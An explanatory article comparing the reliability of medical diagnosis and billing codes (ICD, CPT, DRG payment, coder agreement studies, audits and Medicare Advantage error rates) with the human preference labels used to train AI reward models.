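# What medical coding reliability shows about training AI on human labels

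## What does a medical code record, and why compare it with a preference label?

Medical coding means turning a patient's record into standard alphanumeric codes for diagnoses and procedures. Hospitals employ coders to do this, chiefly so that insurers know what to pay for. Researchers and public health agencies use the same codes to count diseases. AI developers use them as training labels, assuming that a patient whose chart has the code for pneumonia had pneumonia.

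Companies that build AI chatbots depend on a different human label. They show a person, called a rater, two responses to the same request and record which one the rater prefers. A second model learns to predict those choices, and the company uses its predictions to train the chatbot. Coders and raters do different jobs, but both read something under instructions and produce a short label that other people treat as a fact. Researchers have been checking coders' labels since at least the 1970s, so medical coding is a good place to look for problems that preference labels may share.

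### The code systems

Most diagnosis codes come from the International Classification of Diseases, or ICD. It began as a 179-entry list of causes of death that the French physician Jacques Bertillon introduced in 1893, according to *Measuring Diagnoses* (O'Malley, Cook and colleagues, 2005), a review of how errors enter the coding process. The United States now uses an expanded version, ICD-10-CM, which has roughly 72,000 billable codes (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026, *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*).

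ICD-10-CM is organized as a tree. Each of its 22 chapters covers a body system or a type of condition. The chapters are divided into three-character categories, and further characters add detail, up to seven in all. Chapter 19, for instance, covers injuries and poisonings. Within it, T23 covers burns of the wrist and hand, and T23.2 covers second-degree burns there. *Diagnostic consistency between admission and discharge of pediatric cases* gives the example of T23.212A, a second-degree burn of the left thumbnail at the initial encounter.

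The *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027* (2026) require coders to report the full code, and federal law requires coders to follow the guidelines. They come from two federal bodies, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public insurance for older Americans, and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS). Two coders can therefore agree on the chapter and category but differ on the fifth character, so any figure for their agreement depends on which level of the code is compared.

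Procedures have their own coding systems. Physicians and outpatient clinics use Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a list of about 10,000 codes from the American Medical Association. For inpatient procedures, hospitals use ICD-10-PCS, which has 79,258 codes for fiscal year 2027, according to CMS's *ERRATA* (2026).

### One hospital stay, from illness to payment

Suppose a hospital admits a seventy-year-old woman with a fever, a cough and shortness of breath. Her doctor has to infer the disease from symptoms, signs and test results. She may forget to mention a symptom, the doctor may not ask the right question, and the X-ray may be ambiguous. Some conditions have no definitive test. When O'Malley and colleagues wrote, for example, no blood test or scan could confirm a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to part of the brain. They cite overall agreement of just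 57 percent between clinicians on that diagnosis.

The doctor then writes the diagnosis down, and the wording can change the code. One doctor may describe a stroke as an intracerebral hemorrhage while another calls it a cerebrovascular accident. Both are technically correct, but in the ninth revision of the ICD the two phrases lead to different codes, 431 and 436. Doctors also leave things out. In a 1985 review of 1,829 Veterans Administration records that O'Malley and colleagues cite, Lloyd and Rissing traced more than 40 percent of physicians' errors to omissions.

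Once the woman goes home, a coder reads her chart. The coder picks a principal diagnosis, meaning the condition that after study proved chiefly responsible for the admission. The coder then adds secondary diagnoses that called for evaluation, treatment, tests, a longer stay or extra nursing. None of this involves diagnosing anyone. Under the rules of CMS and NCHS, the doctor's statement that a condition exists is sufficient, whatever clinical criteria the doctor applied. If the discharge summary has "probable pneumonia," the hospital coder records pneumonia exactly as if the doctor had been sure. Had a doctor in an outpatient clinic written the same words, the coder would have had to fall back on the cough and the fever. (HIV is an exception. Coders record only confirmed cases, although here too the doctor's word counts as confirmation.)

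Coding rules can keep information out of the record or add it. If the laboratory found the woman's sodium low, the coder cannot record that unless the doctor indicates that it mattered, though the coder may ask. Under the classification, coders also presume a causal link between certain pairs of conditions and record them as related even when no doctor has connected them. In the unusual case where two diagnoses explain the admission equally well and no other rule decides the order, the coder may put either one first, so two coders can follow every rule and still submit different records of the same stay.

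A program called a grouper then sorts the stay into a diagnosis-related group, or DRG, a class of stays that Medicare expects to cost about the same. Medicare had 772 DRGs in fiscal year 2026, and HFMA, a hospital finance association, counts 768 for fiscal year 2027. The group often depends on the secondary diagnoses. CMS's current *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* (2026) puts a stay for simple pneumonia in DRG 195 if no secondary diagnosis counts as a complication or comorbidity, in DRG 194 if one does, and in DRG 193 if one counts as a major complication or comorbidity.

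The payment is, at its core, a multiplication, which the agency sets out in CMS's *MS-DRG Classifications and Software*:

payment = hospital's rate per case × weight of the DRG

The weight is the average resources that stays in the group require, relative to the average across all groups. The national operating base rate for fiscal year 2026 is $6,753, before adjustments for local wages, teaching and other factors, according to *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025), a guide from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. For heart transplants and heart-assist implants, a secondary diagnosis can more than double the payment. The price list in Kentucky Medicaid's *Inpatient Hospital* has a weight of 28.02 for a stay with a major complication or comorbidity and 11.33 for one without. Multiplied by the national base rate, those weights come to about $189,000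 and $77,000.

Most conditions involve much smaller sums, but they are still large enough to be tempting. O'Malley and colleagues estimate a gain of more than $2,000 from recording a urinary tract infection as septicemia. This is upcoding if neither the record nor the patient's condition supports the septicemia code.

Codes also determine what insurers receive. Under risk adjustment in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the government pays a plan more for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs. A DRG sets a hospital's payment for a stay that has already happened, while risk adjustment sets an insurer's payment for covering a person over a period ahead. Recording diabetes at a routine visit may raise the plan's income without raising the doctor's fee, so how thoroughly a clinic records its patients' conditions can depend on who is paying.

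### Reliability, validity and two sorts of error

Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent labeling of the same item gives the same label. Validity is how well the label matches the fact it is meant to record. Labels can easily be high in one and low in the other. For example, if two coders do their job and both record "probable pneumonia" as pneumonia, they agree perfectly, but both codes are wrong if the patient had heart failure.

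O'Malley and colleagues treat coding as a measurement in which the disease is the true variable and the code is the observed one. They caution that comparing the diagnoses of two physicians who examine the same patients tests the reliability of diagnosis, while comparing a coder's codes with those of a physician who reads the same charts tests the coding but not whether the diagnosis was right.

A medical code can be wrong about the patient's condition. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Research Suggests Use of Billing Codes to Find Diagnoses* covers a study that compared outpatient hernia codes with medical images. Of the 28,600 patients who had both a hernia code and images, only 36 percent actually had a hernia. Studies of heart attack codes have usually started with true cases and measured how many the codes caught. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* cites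 an earlier review in which that share ranged from 36 to 94 percent, with notable differences between principal and secondary diagnoses. Because the results vary this much and the studies measure different things, a single figure for "the accuracy of medical codes" would not mean much.

For anyone who trains a model on codes, it matters a great deal whether the errors are random. Random error is a slip that has nothing to do with the patient or the workplace, such as a misread line or a mistyped digit. Suppose slips of this sort flip a yes-or-no diabetes label in 5 percent of charts, whatever the chart contains. If the true chance of diabetes given a particular chart is p, the chance that the chart carries a diabetes label is

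0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.9p

When the disease is rare, a simple count of these labels will overestimate how many patients have it. But the chance of a label still rises with p, so a model with enough data can rank the patients correctly by risk.

Systematic differences in practice do not average out in this way. If one hospital records diabetes because it appears on an old problem list, and another records it only when a doctor has treated it during the stay, the label depends on the hospital as well as the patient. A model then has to learn the hospital's habit to predict the labels well, and more charts from the same hospital will only make it better at reproducing that habit. Here, "labeler practice" means the conventions, thresholds, shortcuts and incentives that, apart from the facts, shape which label someone gives.

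### Three measures of agreement

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of charts on which two coders agree, but they would agree on some charts by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts that luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two coders would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at their usual rate without looking at the chart. Suppose coders A and B each review the same 100 charts and decide whether to record diabetes.

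| | B records diabetes | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A records diabetes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A does not | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 of the 100 charts, so observed agreement is 0.85. By chance, both would record diabetes in 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of charts and both would omit it in 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, which gives a chance agreement of 0.60. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

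Kappa depends on how common the condition is. If the 15 disagreements stay the same, but both coders record diabetes in only 2 charts and neither records it in 83, observed agreement is still 0.85. Chance agreement rises to about 0.83, and kappa falls to about 0.13.

A single yes-or-no question suits kappa well. A coder's real output, though, is a set of codes out of some 72,000, nearly all of which both coders leave out, and agreement about the absences would swamp everything else. Jaccard similarity counts only codes that at least one coder used:

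J = number of codes in both sets / number of codes in either set

If A records pneumonia, diabetes and hypertension, and B records pneumonia, diabetes, anemia and kidney disease, they share 2 of the 5 codes, so J is 0.4.

Developers who score a medical coding model usually report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, measured against reference codes that they treat as correct. Precision is the share of the model's codes that appear in the reference set. Recall is the share of the reference codes that the model assigned.

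F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With A's list as the prediction and B's as the reference, precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is about 0.57. Reversing the roles would leave F1 unchanged but alter its interpretation, because this use of F1 treats the reference list as correct by definition. Shing and colleagues object that it relies on an unstated assumption that every competent coder would produce the same codes from the same note. A defensible code, meaning one that an independent auditor judges supportable from the note, still lowers the model's score if the reference coder left it out.

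### Preference labels and reward models

A preference label records which of two AI responses a rater preferred. Raters cannot sit in judgment over every response a chatbot produces during training, so developers use their choices to train a reward model, which takes in a request and a response and gives out a single number, r. The usual bridge between numbers and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

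P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give each response a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which for each pair means reducing −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a request would change nothing. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

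The formula has no term for the rater. The best-fitting scores for two responses are equal if every rater is indifferent and picks at random, but also if half the raters firmly prefer A and the other half firmly prefer B. If the raters all tend to favor long answers, length will raise the same score that accuracy does.

### The two chains side by side

| | Medical coding | Preference labeling |
|---|---|---|
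| What people want to know | The patient's condition | The quality of the response |
| What the labeler has to go on | The chart | What the rater can see and has time to check |
| The label | A code | A preference |

The two kinds of label are most alike in the middle row. A coder cannot recover a disease that the doctor never wrote down. A rater who compares two answers about a drug dose without knowing the right dose has to rely on other things, perhaps how clear or confident each answer sounds. In both cases, the label can fit the evidence the labeler had and still be a poor guide to the facts.

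The bottom and top rows match less well. Coders choose among tens of thousands of codes using a 121-page rulebook, while a rater may only have to pick left or right. Whether the woman had pneumonia is also a matter of fact, even if it is hard to establish, but it is less clear that there is a fact about which of two poems is better, beyond what readers prefer. To the extent that there isn't, a preference label may not stand in for anything.

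So the comparison needs testing for both medical codes and preference labels. When people assign labels under conventions and incentives, how much does a model trained on those labels learn about the thing they describe, and how much about the labelers' practices? And how far does the answer for medical codes apply to reward models trained on human preferences?

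## How often do two coders assign the same codes?

A hospital normally has one coder code each stay, so to measure agreement, researchers have to give the same records to other coders. A team in Germany had 27 medical managers from hospitals code 34 discharge letters and 13 coding specialists code 12. Managers agreed with each other on the full ICD-10 code for the principal diagnosis 29.2 percent of the time (kappa 0.27), and specialists did so 46.8 percent of the time (kappa 0.42).

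Even the specialists disagreed about the main diagnosis slightly more often than they agreed. In other studies, agreement on the main diagnosis is above 80 percent, while agreement on secondary diagnoses can fall below 20 percent. Some coders may be better than others, but the researchers also gave their coders very different tasks.

### How finely the code divides diseases

When the German team compared only the chapter of each code, agreement rose to 78.3 percent for managers and 80.8 percent for specialists, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.72. The specialists' lead almost disappeared, perhaps because their training helps most with the last few characters of a code. But the two groups worked on different numbers of letters, so the comparison is loose.

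Coders of death certificates also agree more often on the broad chapter than on the specific code. Two official German coding offices gave the same three-digit code to only 56 percent of 372 certificates but put 78.2 percent in the same ICD-10 chapter, according to *Reliability of coding causes of death with ICD-10 in Germany* (2010).

Agreement can be much higher than this. In *Coding reliability and agreement of International Classification of Disease, 10th revision (ICD-10)* (Peng, Eastwood and colleagues, 2018), auditors recoded the main diagnosis for a sample of 1,636 visits to 11 emergency departments in Alberta, Canada, using the same charts as the hospitals' coders. The auditors matched the hospital's coder on the first three digits of the code in 86.5 percent of charts, and on the first four in 82.2 percent.

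A nurse and a coding specialist then sorted the 297 disagreements by type. In 70 of them, the two coders had used different codes for the same condition, such as R07.4 (unspecified chest pain) and R07.3 (other chest pain). In another 62, the conditions were similar, and often one code was more specific. Only 49 disagreements, about 3 percent of all the charts, involved completely different conditions. A split between R07.3 and R07.4 doesn't change a researcher's count of patients with chest pain, but it makes the full code harder for a model to predict.

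The newest revision, ICD-11, lets coders add detail by attaching further codes to a main "stem" code, which is called postcoordination. *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a national pilot in China. After a two-day online course, coders took an exam that included 25 short case summaries and diagnostic statements. The researchers measured agreement among 58 coders, one drawn at random from each hospital, and got a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.792. Alpha is a relative of kappa that works for any number of coders.

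Alpha was 0.852 for the seven cases that needed no added codes and 0.761 for the 18 that did. For the item "mild dementia caused by late onset Alzheimer disease," 31 percent of coders left out the required code for Alzheimer's. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier ICD-11 study by Eisele, in which alpha was 0.672 for four-character codes but 0.251 for full codes.

### The main diagnosis and the rest

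Coders agree far less about secondary diagnoses than about primary ones. For *Potential loss of revenue due to errors in clinical coding* (Zafirah, Nur and colleagues, 2018), an independent senior coder with more than 30 years of experience recoded 464 records from a Malaysian teaching hospital. The senior coder disagreed with the hospital's primary diagnosis code in 49.8 percent of the records (kappa 0.495) and with its secondary diagnosis codes in 81.3 percent (kappa 0.108). In obstetrics and gynecology, kappa for secondary diagnoses was 0.038, barely better than chance.

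Part of the gap comes from the number of codes being compared. Each record has one primary diagnosis, but coders decide how many secondary diagnoses to list. A single difference anywhere in the list probably counted as a disagreement, so long lists would rarely match. If two coders had an 80 percent chance of agreeing on each of five secondary codes, independently of the others, their full lists would match only about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵).

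Coders can also agree on which diseases a patient had but disagree on which is the main one. Peng and colleagues cite Canadian inpatient data in which agreement on the main diagnosis was around 77 percent at three digits. Agreement rises to about 85 percent if the role each coder gave the diagnosis is ignored. Countries also define the main condition differently. It can be the reason for admission or the condition that used the most resources, according to *Describing agreement in the Main Condition coding field* by Wiebe, Quan and colleagues. A patient who comes in with a broken hip and then spends weeks on a ventilator with pneumonia would get a different main diagnosis under each definition.

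Intensive care patients often have several serious conditions at once, which makes all of these choices harder. *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients* (Misset, Nakache and colleagues, 2008) examined 100 records from a French research database. The physician treating each patient had already coded the stay. Two senior physicians from other intensive care units recoded it without seeing the original codes. Of all the codes assigned, 18 percent came from all three physicians, 30 percent from two of them, and 52 percent from only one. Kappa across the three was 0.26.

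The French study ignored the order of the codes, so a recoder who listed the original main diagnosis in fourth place still counted as agreeing. Even so, both recoders listed that diagnosis for only 34 percent of patients. Only one recoder listed it for 35 percent, and neither did for 31 percent.

### What the coder reads

The German comparison also included 118 medical students, who agreed with one another more than the managers or the specialists did. *Kodierübungen im Medizinstudium* (Stausberg and Lehmann, 2005) describes the students' exercise. Each student took home one of 15 kidney cases and had up to two weeks to code it. Between students who coded the same case, the Jaccard similarity averaged 0.46 on full codes and 0.87 on chapters. The managers averaged 0.21 on full codes.

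The students had an easier job, though. They received a list of diagnoses and only had to look up a code for each, while the managers had to identify the diagnoses from a letter. Stausberg and Lehmann partly attribute the doctors' weaker results to Germany's 193 coding guidelines, whose exceptions they think confuse coders, and to the doctors' workload and dislike of coding. They may be right, but the students' easier task could explain the difference just as well.

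The students didn't have to diagnose anyone or interpret a chart, yet only 59.3 percent of their codes matched the reference solution. They were beginners, but some of the disagreement evidently arises just from looking up the codes.

China's exam resembled the students' homework more than a coder's daily work. Zhang and colleagues warn that their cases were limited and controlled, and that reliability on real records could differ. The pilot hospitals were also leading institutions in their regions.

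In France, the treating physicians had known their patients, while the two recoders had only a summary of two or three typed pages. That may explain why the recoders' codes differed from the original ones, but it cannot explain why they differed from each other, since both recoders read the same pages. For acute respiratory failure, the most frequent diagnosis in the sample, kappa was about 0.25 between either recoder and the treating physician. It was higher between the two recoders, at 0.42, but still well short of full agreement.

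Missing paperwork probably also matters. In a Malaysian study, the odds of a coding error were about 143 times higher when the discharge summary was incomplete. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 40 to 508. The same senior coder also judged both the paperwork and the codes.

### Who checks whom

A second coder who can see the first coder's answer may let a borderline choice stand, which makes agreement look better than it is. A reviewer whose job is to find errors might instead change borderline codes, making agreement look worse. The French recoders worked blind, while the Malaysian senior coder reviewed the existing codes. Where the two versions differed, Zafirah and colleagues treated the senior coder's as correct if their casemix experts approved it. Their "coding errors" are therefore differences from one person's reading. That person had also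 trained the hospital's coders, so one might have expected their codes to match more often.

The auditor's identity may matter in the Canadian study, too. Agreement at four digits ranged from 57.9 percent in one emergency department to 93.4 percent in another. At three digits it was 93.9 percent in Calgary and 74.3 percent in Edmonton. Peng and colleagues suggest that hospitals differ in how they chart, treat and code. But some of the gap between the cities could come from differences between auditors, because a single coding coordinator audited every record from Calgary, while elsewhere students did the first pass and experienced coordinators checked their work.

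Three coders also agree less often than two. In the French study, both recoders matched the original main diagnosis for 34 percent of patients, and only one did for another 35 percent. The average recoder therefore matched it for 34 + 35/2 = 51.5 percent, close to the 50.2 percent in Malaysia and the 46.8 percent among German specialists. In all three countries, a second coding of a hospital inpatient's main diagnosis matched the first about half the time, although the French rule for counting a match was more generous.

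### How common the condition is

Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is often close to the raw agreement rate when coders choose among thousands of codes, because they seldom pick the same one by chance. Stausberg and Lehmann make this point about the 12,401 codes in the German classification. In Canada, 86.5 percent agreement gave a kappa of 0.86. Chance matters more when a few answers are very common.

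The Malaysian figures are a good illustration. Agreement was almost the same for primary diagnoses (50.2 percent) and primary procedures (49.1 percent), but the kappas were 0.495 and 0.159. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the chance agreement behind each figure:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − κ) / (1 − κ)

This comes to about 1 percent for diagnoses and 39 percent for procedures. Many records probably had the same entry in the procedure field, perhaps "no procedure".

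Raw agreement makes the French coding of shock look more reliable than it was, for a similar reason. All three physicians agreed on 78 of the 100 patients, but for 69 of those, none of them coded shock. At least one physician coded shock in the other 31 patients, and all three did in only 9 of those 31 (29 percent).

Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a ranking. In *Assessing the reliability of pediatric emergency medicine billing code assignment*, physicians and a billing auditor agreed on the code for 68.7 percent of 150 visits. They agreed more often in triage level 5, the least urgent, than in level 2 (73.9 against 66.7 percent). But level 5 scored lower on AC2, a chance-corrected measure that gives partial credit for near misses (0.49 against 0.75). Each level included a few dozen visits at most, so the exact values are uncertain.

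### Billing codes for office visits

American doctors bill for an office visit with a CPT code for its level, which depends on how much work the visit involved. Traditionally, there have been only five levels for new patients and five for established ones. For *Current Procedural Terminology Coding*, King, Lipsky and Sharp (2000) sent six invented visit notes to five certified experts who had taught coding. All five experts chose the same code for only one of the six notes.

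All five experts chose 99202, but for different reasons. Three judged the medical decision-making moderately complex and two judged it straightforward, while their ratings of the patient history ranged from the lowest level to the highest. King and colleagues suspect that the experts formed an overall impression of the visit and then rated the components to fit it. However, the disagreements never exceeded one level.

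In a later survey reported by PsychiatryOnline, King's team sent six notes to 300 certified coders and got 136 replies. The coders agreed on the right code 58.7 percent of the time, with "right" apparently meaning the most common answer. If so, two coders picked at random would have chosen the same code about half the time at best.

The same coders can agree more often on the same charts when the coding rules change. *Variability in Code Selection Using the 1995 and 1998 HCFA Documentation Guidelines* (2000) had a faculty physician, a resident and a professional coder review 1,069 real charts from family doctors' offices. All three agreed on 31.0 percent of visits under Medicare's 1995 guidelines and 44.3 percent under a 1998 proposal. The proposal had one fewer level of medical decision-making, which left them fewer ways to differ.

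This kind of disagreement can end up in the data for an AI system. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the development of an automated coder. An expert recoded 117 visits that a professional coder had already coded, and the two agreed on 52 (44 percent). The researchers labeled those visits "Platinum" and treated their codes as the more reliable ground truth. The same expert then coded the visits used to test the system, so a model that had learned to code like the professional would have lost points.

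Some of these differences are not random mistakes. Relias Media's *The Documentation-Coding Connection* summarizes a study in which Bentley and colleagues compared the agencies that coded emergency charts for one Michigan hospital system. Agreement was only poor to fair, and the agencies differed significantly in how often they used each code. Coders who make occasional random mistakes at similar rates should produce similar mixes of codes.

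### Which figures can be compared

| Study | Who coded, and from what | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German managers | 27 managers, discharge letters | Principal diagnosis, full code | 29.2%, κ = 0.27 |
| German specialists | 13 specialists, discharge letters | Principal diagnosis, full code | 46.8%, κ = 0.42 |
| Stausberg and Lehmann | 118 students, lists of diagnoses | All diagnoses, full code | Mean Jaccard 0.46 |
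| Peng and colleagues | Hospital coder and auditor, emergency charts | Main diagnosis, four digits | 82.2%, κ = 0.82 |
| Misset and colleagues | Treating physician and two blind recoders, intensive care records | All diagnoses, up to four characters | 18% of codes chosen by all three, κ = 0.26 |
| Zafirah and colleagues | Hospital coders and one senior coder, full notes | Primary diagnosis | 50.2%, κ = 0.495 |
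| Zafirah and colleagues | Same | Secondary diagnoses | 18.7%, κ = 0.108 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 58 coders, 25 exam items | Full ICD-11 answer | α = 0.792 |
| PsychiatryOnline | 136 coders, six invented notes | Level of office visit | 58.7% |

The safest comparisons are within a single study, such as full code against chapter, three digits against four, or primary diagnosis against secondary, because the coders and the records stay the same. Comparisons between rows are much weaker. An emergency visit is usually simpler to code than a hospital stay, and the Canadian researchers stopped at the fourth digit, so the Canadian coders did not necessarily work more carefully than the German specialists. China's 0.792 comes from an exam in which nobody had to read a full chart, so it doesn't show that ICD-11 has solved coder disagreement.

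Some of the numbers are on different scales. The students' Jaccard similarity of 0.46 covers whole sets of codes, while the specialists' kappa of 0.42 covers a single diagnosis, so the higher number does not show better agreement. Likewise, 58.7 percent agreement is a weaker result when coders choose among a handful of visit levels than when they choose among thousands of diagnoses.

The table leaves out another Canadian figure because it doesn't compare two coders. Sandhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing terminology mappings to ICD-10 coded data in Discharge Abstract Database (DAD)*, linked almost 500,000 hospital records. They found 43.4 percent agreement at three digits between the coded record and a problem list that clinicians had kept and software had translated into ICD-10. The two documents have different purposes, so the figure is weak evidence of how often two coders would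 agree.

### High agreement, wrong answer

Suppose 40 of 1,000 emergency patients have dangerously high potassium. Laboratory tests detect it in all 40, but the doctors write down the diagnosis for only 6. Coder A assigns the code to all 6, and coder B assigns it to 5 of them.

| | B records high potassium | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A records high potassium | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| A does not | 0 | 994 | 994 |
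| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

The coders agree on 999 of 1,000 charts, and kappa is about 0.91, higher than any kappa in the table of studies. Yet coder A identifies only 6 of the 40 patients who had the condition (15 percent). Neither coder has broken a rule, and a third, equally careful coder would not find the other 34 patients.

Peng and colleagues cite a study in which ICD-10 codes identified 15 percent of patients with high potassium and 7.5 percent of those with low sodium. Patients without these conditions almost never received the codes for them (specificity was above 99 percent).

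Low agreement can make coding look worse than it is. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu (2026) studied a different kind of coding, in which people sort text into categories for social research. Three trained people and five AI language models each labeled 2,560 messages from educators, using a codebook with 72 items. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.52 between two people but only 0.30 between a person and a model. Researchers would usually conclude from this that the models did worse. An outside expert then compared sets of codes 855 times without knowing who or what had produced them. The expert preferred the human coding 51.5 percent of the time and the models' 48.5 percent, a difference well within chance. Liu used only one expert, though, and a second might have chosen differently.

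## What do coding audits count as an error?

In a coding audit, an auditor codes the record again, and any difference from the auditor's version counts as an error in the original. In a reliability study, by contrast, either coder might be right when two disagree. People usually call the audit result "accuracy," but most auditors compare the code with the chart and never check either one against the patient.

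Accuracy in this sense varies a great deal. *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System* (Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review by Burns and colleagues in which the median was 83.2 percent and results ranged from 50.5 to 97.8 percent. The share of wrong codes therefore ranged from about one in two to about one in 45. Hospitals surely differ in accuracy, but a hospital's result also depends on which records the auditor picks, what the auditor reads and how close a code has to come to count as a match.

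### How an audit works

Azzeri and colleagues audited a Malaysian teaching hospital that discharged about 31,000 patients in 2023. They drew 445 stays at random from four groups of departments. A medical officer trained in coding read each discharge summary and chose a code for the principal diagnosis without seeing the hospital's code. The officer and a coding expert then had to agree on the code, and a senior expert decided when they couldn't.

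The audit counted the hospital's code as accurate only if it was identical to the auditors' code. By that rule, 340 of the 445 codes (76.4 percent) were accurate. A wrong final character counted as much as a wrong disease, so a looser rule would probably have given the same records a higher score.

Auditors extrapolate from a sample to the whole hospital by assuming that the records they didn't read contain errors at the same rate. For a random sample of 445, the 95 percent margin of error is about four percentage points either way. That margin accounts for chance in which records were drawn, but not for mistakes by the auditors. Only four coders had assigned all 445 codes, so the result might have been different with other staff.

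Accuracy depended heavily on whether the discharge summary was complete. The researchers called a summary complete if the doctor had written a principal diagnosis without abbreviations or vague entries such as "unwell." The hospital's code matched the auditors' in 81.4 percent of the 392 records with complete summaries, but in only about 40 percent (21) of the 53 records without them.

Poor notes probably cause coding errors, but the auditors had to work from the same notes. If a summary contains nothing more specific than "fever," the auditor is also partly guessing, and two guesses can easily differ. The audit is therefore least trustworthy where it finds errors most often. Better summaries would not have prevented all the mismatches, because 73 of the 105 came from records with complete summaries.

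The coders' experience and education made no significant difference. Codes that took four days or more to finalize matched less often than faster ones (68.5 versus 79.4 percent), though this may be because hard charts take longer.

The earlier Malaysian study by Zafirah and colleagues found about twice the rate of mismatches. Incomplete paperwork is a more likely explanation than the one Azzeri and colleagues suggest. Only 7 percent of the summaries in the earlier study were complete, although by a more demanding definition. The lack of blinding in the earlier review may also have contributed. Azzeri and colleagues suggest that their own rate was lower because they looked only at the principal diagnosis, but that can't explain the difference because the earlier rate was also for primary diagnoses alone.

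### The chart and the patient

Suppose a hospital codes a patient as having heart failure. An auditor who has only the chart can check whether it supports the code, but not whether the patient actually has heart failure. If the chart wrongly records heart failure, the auditor will count the code as correct.

| | Chart supports the code | Chart does not support the code |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has heart failure | Passes | Counts as an error |
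| Patient does not have heart failure | Passes | Counts as an error |

The two rows are identical, because the patient's actual condition has no effect on the outcome.

Medicare's checks on private insurers show how much can depend on the notes. These insurers' Medicare Advantage plans covered 35 million people in 2025. CMS doesn't verify the diagnoses behind its risk-adjusted payments before it pays, but it later estimates how much of the money was improper. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, describes the procedure in *Program Integrity* (2026).

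CMS draws a sample of payments and asks the plans for the members' medical records. Contractors first decide whether each record is valid. A record can fail because it lacks a signature, a date or the provider's credentials, or because it comes from the wrong type of provider. The contractors then decide whether the valid records support the diagnoses. A diagnosis can fail because the notes contradict it, the patient no longer has the condition, the plan broke a coding guideline, or the diagnosis came from the patient instead of a provider. A second reviewer has to confirm any finding that a diagnosis is unsupported. If a reviewer is unsure, a panel can decide.

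A payment for the care of a woman with diabetes can count as improper because her doctor left the credentials off a note. A dishonest provider might pass by writing false notes, since GAO points out that reviews of this kind check whether documents are present and can't be expected to detect forged ones. CMS warns in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) that the results do not measure fraud.

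Nor do they show whether a plan records more diagnoses than traditional Medicare would for similar patients, as long as the charts support them.

### What 6.09 percent means

For fiscal year 2025, CMS estimated that 6.09 percent of Medicare Advantage payments were in error. The estimate covers payments for calendar year 2023. According to CMS's *Part C Improper Payment Measure (Part C IPM) Fiscal Year 2025*, the plans received $21.43 billion too much for some members and $2.23 billion too little for others, out of $388.72 billion in total:

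error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) / total payments = (21.43 + 2.23) / 388.72 ≈ 6.09%

The error total adds overpayments and underpayments together instead of letting them cancel out. Subtracting underpayments from overpayments gives a net overpayment of $19.20 billion, or 4.94 percent. Cases in which a plan did not send adequate records account for $0.87 billion. Most of the rest is for diagnoses that reviewers could not find support for in the records they received.

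The American error rate of 6.09 percent is a share of dollars, while the Malaysian hospital's 23.6 percent is a share of codes, so the two figures don't show that American coding is four times as accurate. Medicare also pays by condition category, a group of related diagnosis codes that count the same toward a member's risk score. If the plan and the reviewer choose different codes from the same category, the payment is still right. Coders might therefore disagree often about the last character of a code without changing the payment error rate.

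MedPAC (2026) defines improper payments as those that don't conform to Medicare's policies, or for which there is too little information to tell whether they do. By that definition, Medicare made an estimated $56.7 billion in improper payments in fiscal 2025, including $28.8 billion in the traditional program.

### How a rule change removed most underpayments

The yearly results contain a sudden break. Each figure below is a percentage of Medicare Advantage payments.

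| Fiscal year | Overpaid | Underpaid | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.67 | 3.11 | 6.78 |
| 2021 | 6.73 | 3.55 | 10.28 |
| 2022 | 4.93 | 0.49 | 5.42 |
| 2023 | 5.32 | 0.69 | 6.01 |
| 2024 | 5.06 | 0.55 | 5.61 |
| 2025 | 5.51 | 0.57 | 6.09 |

Underpayments were between 2.9 and 3.55 percent every year from 2016 to 2021, then fell to 0.49 percent and have stayed below 0.7 percent since. They fell because CMS changed what it counted as an error, not because plans reported conditions more thoroughly. Previously, if reviewers found a condition in the chart that the plan had failed to report, CMS counted the payment the plan had missed as an error. CMS stopped counting these newly found diagnoses starting with payments for 2020, which appear in the fiscal 2022 results.

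Suppose a plan reports that a member has diabetes and heart failure. The reviewers find support for the diabetes but not the heart failure, and they also find lung disease that the plan never reported. Heart failure is worth $3,000 a year and lung disease $2,500.

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayment (heart failure) | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Underpayment (lung disease) | $2,500 | Not counted |
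| Total error | $5,500 | $3,000 |
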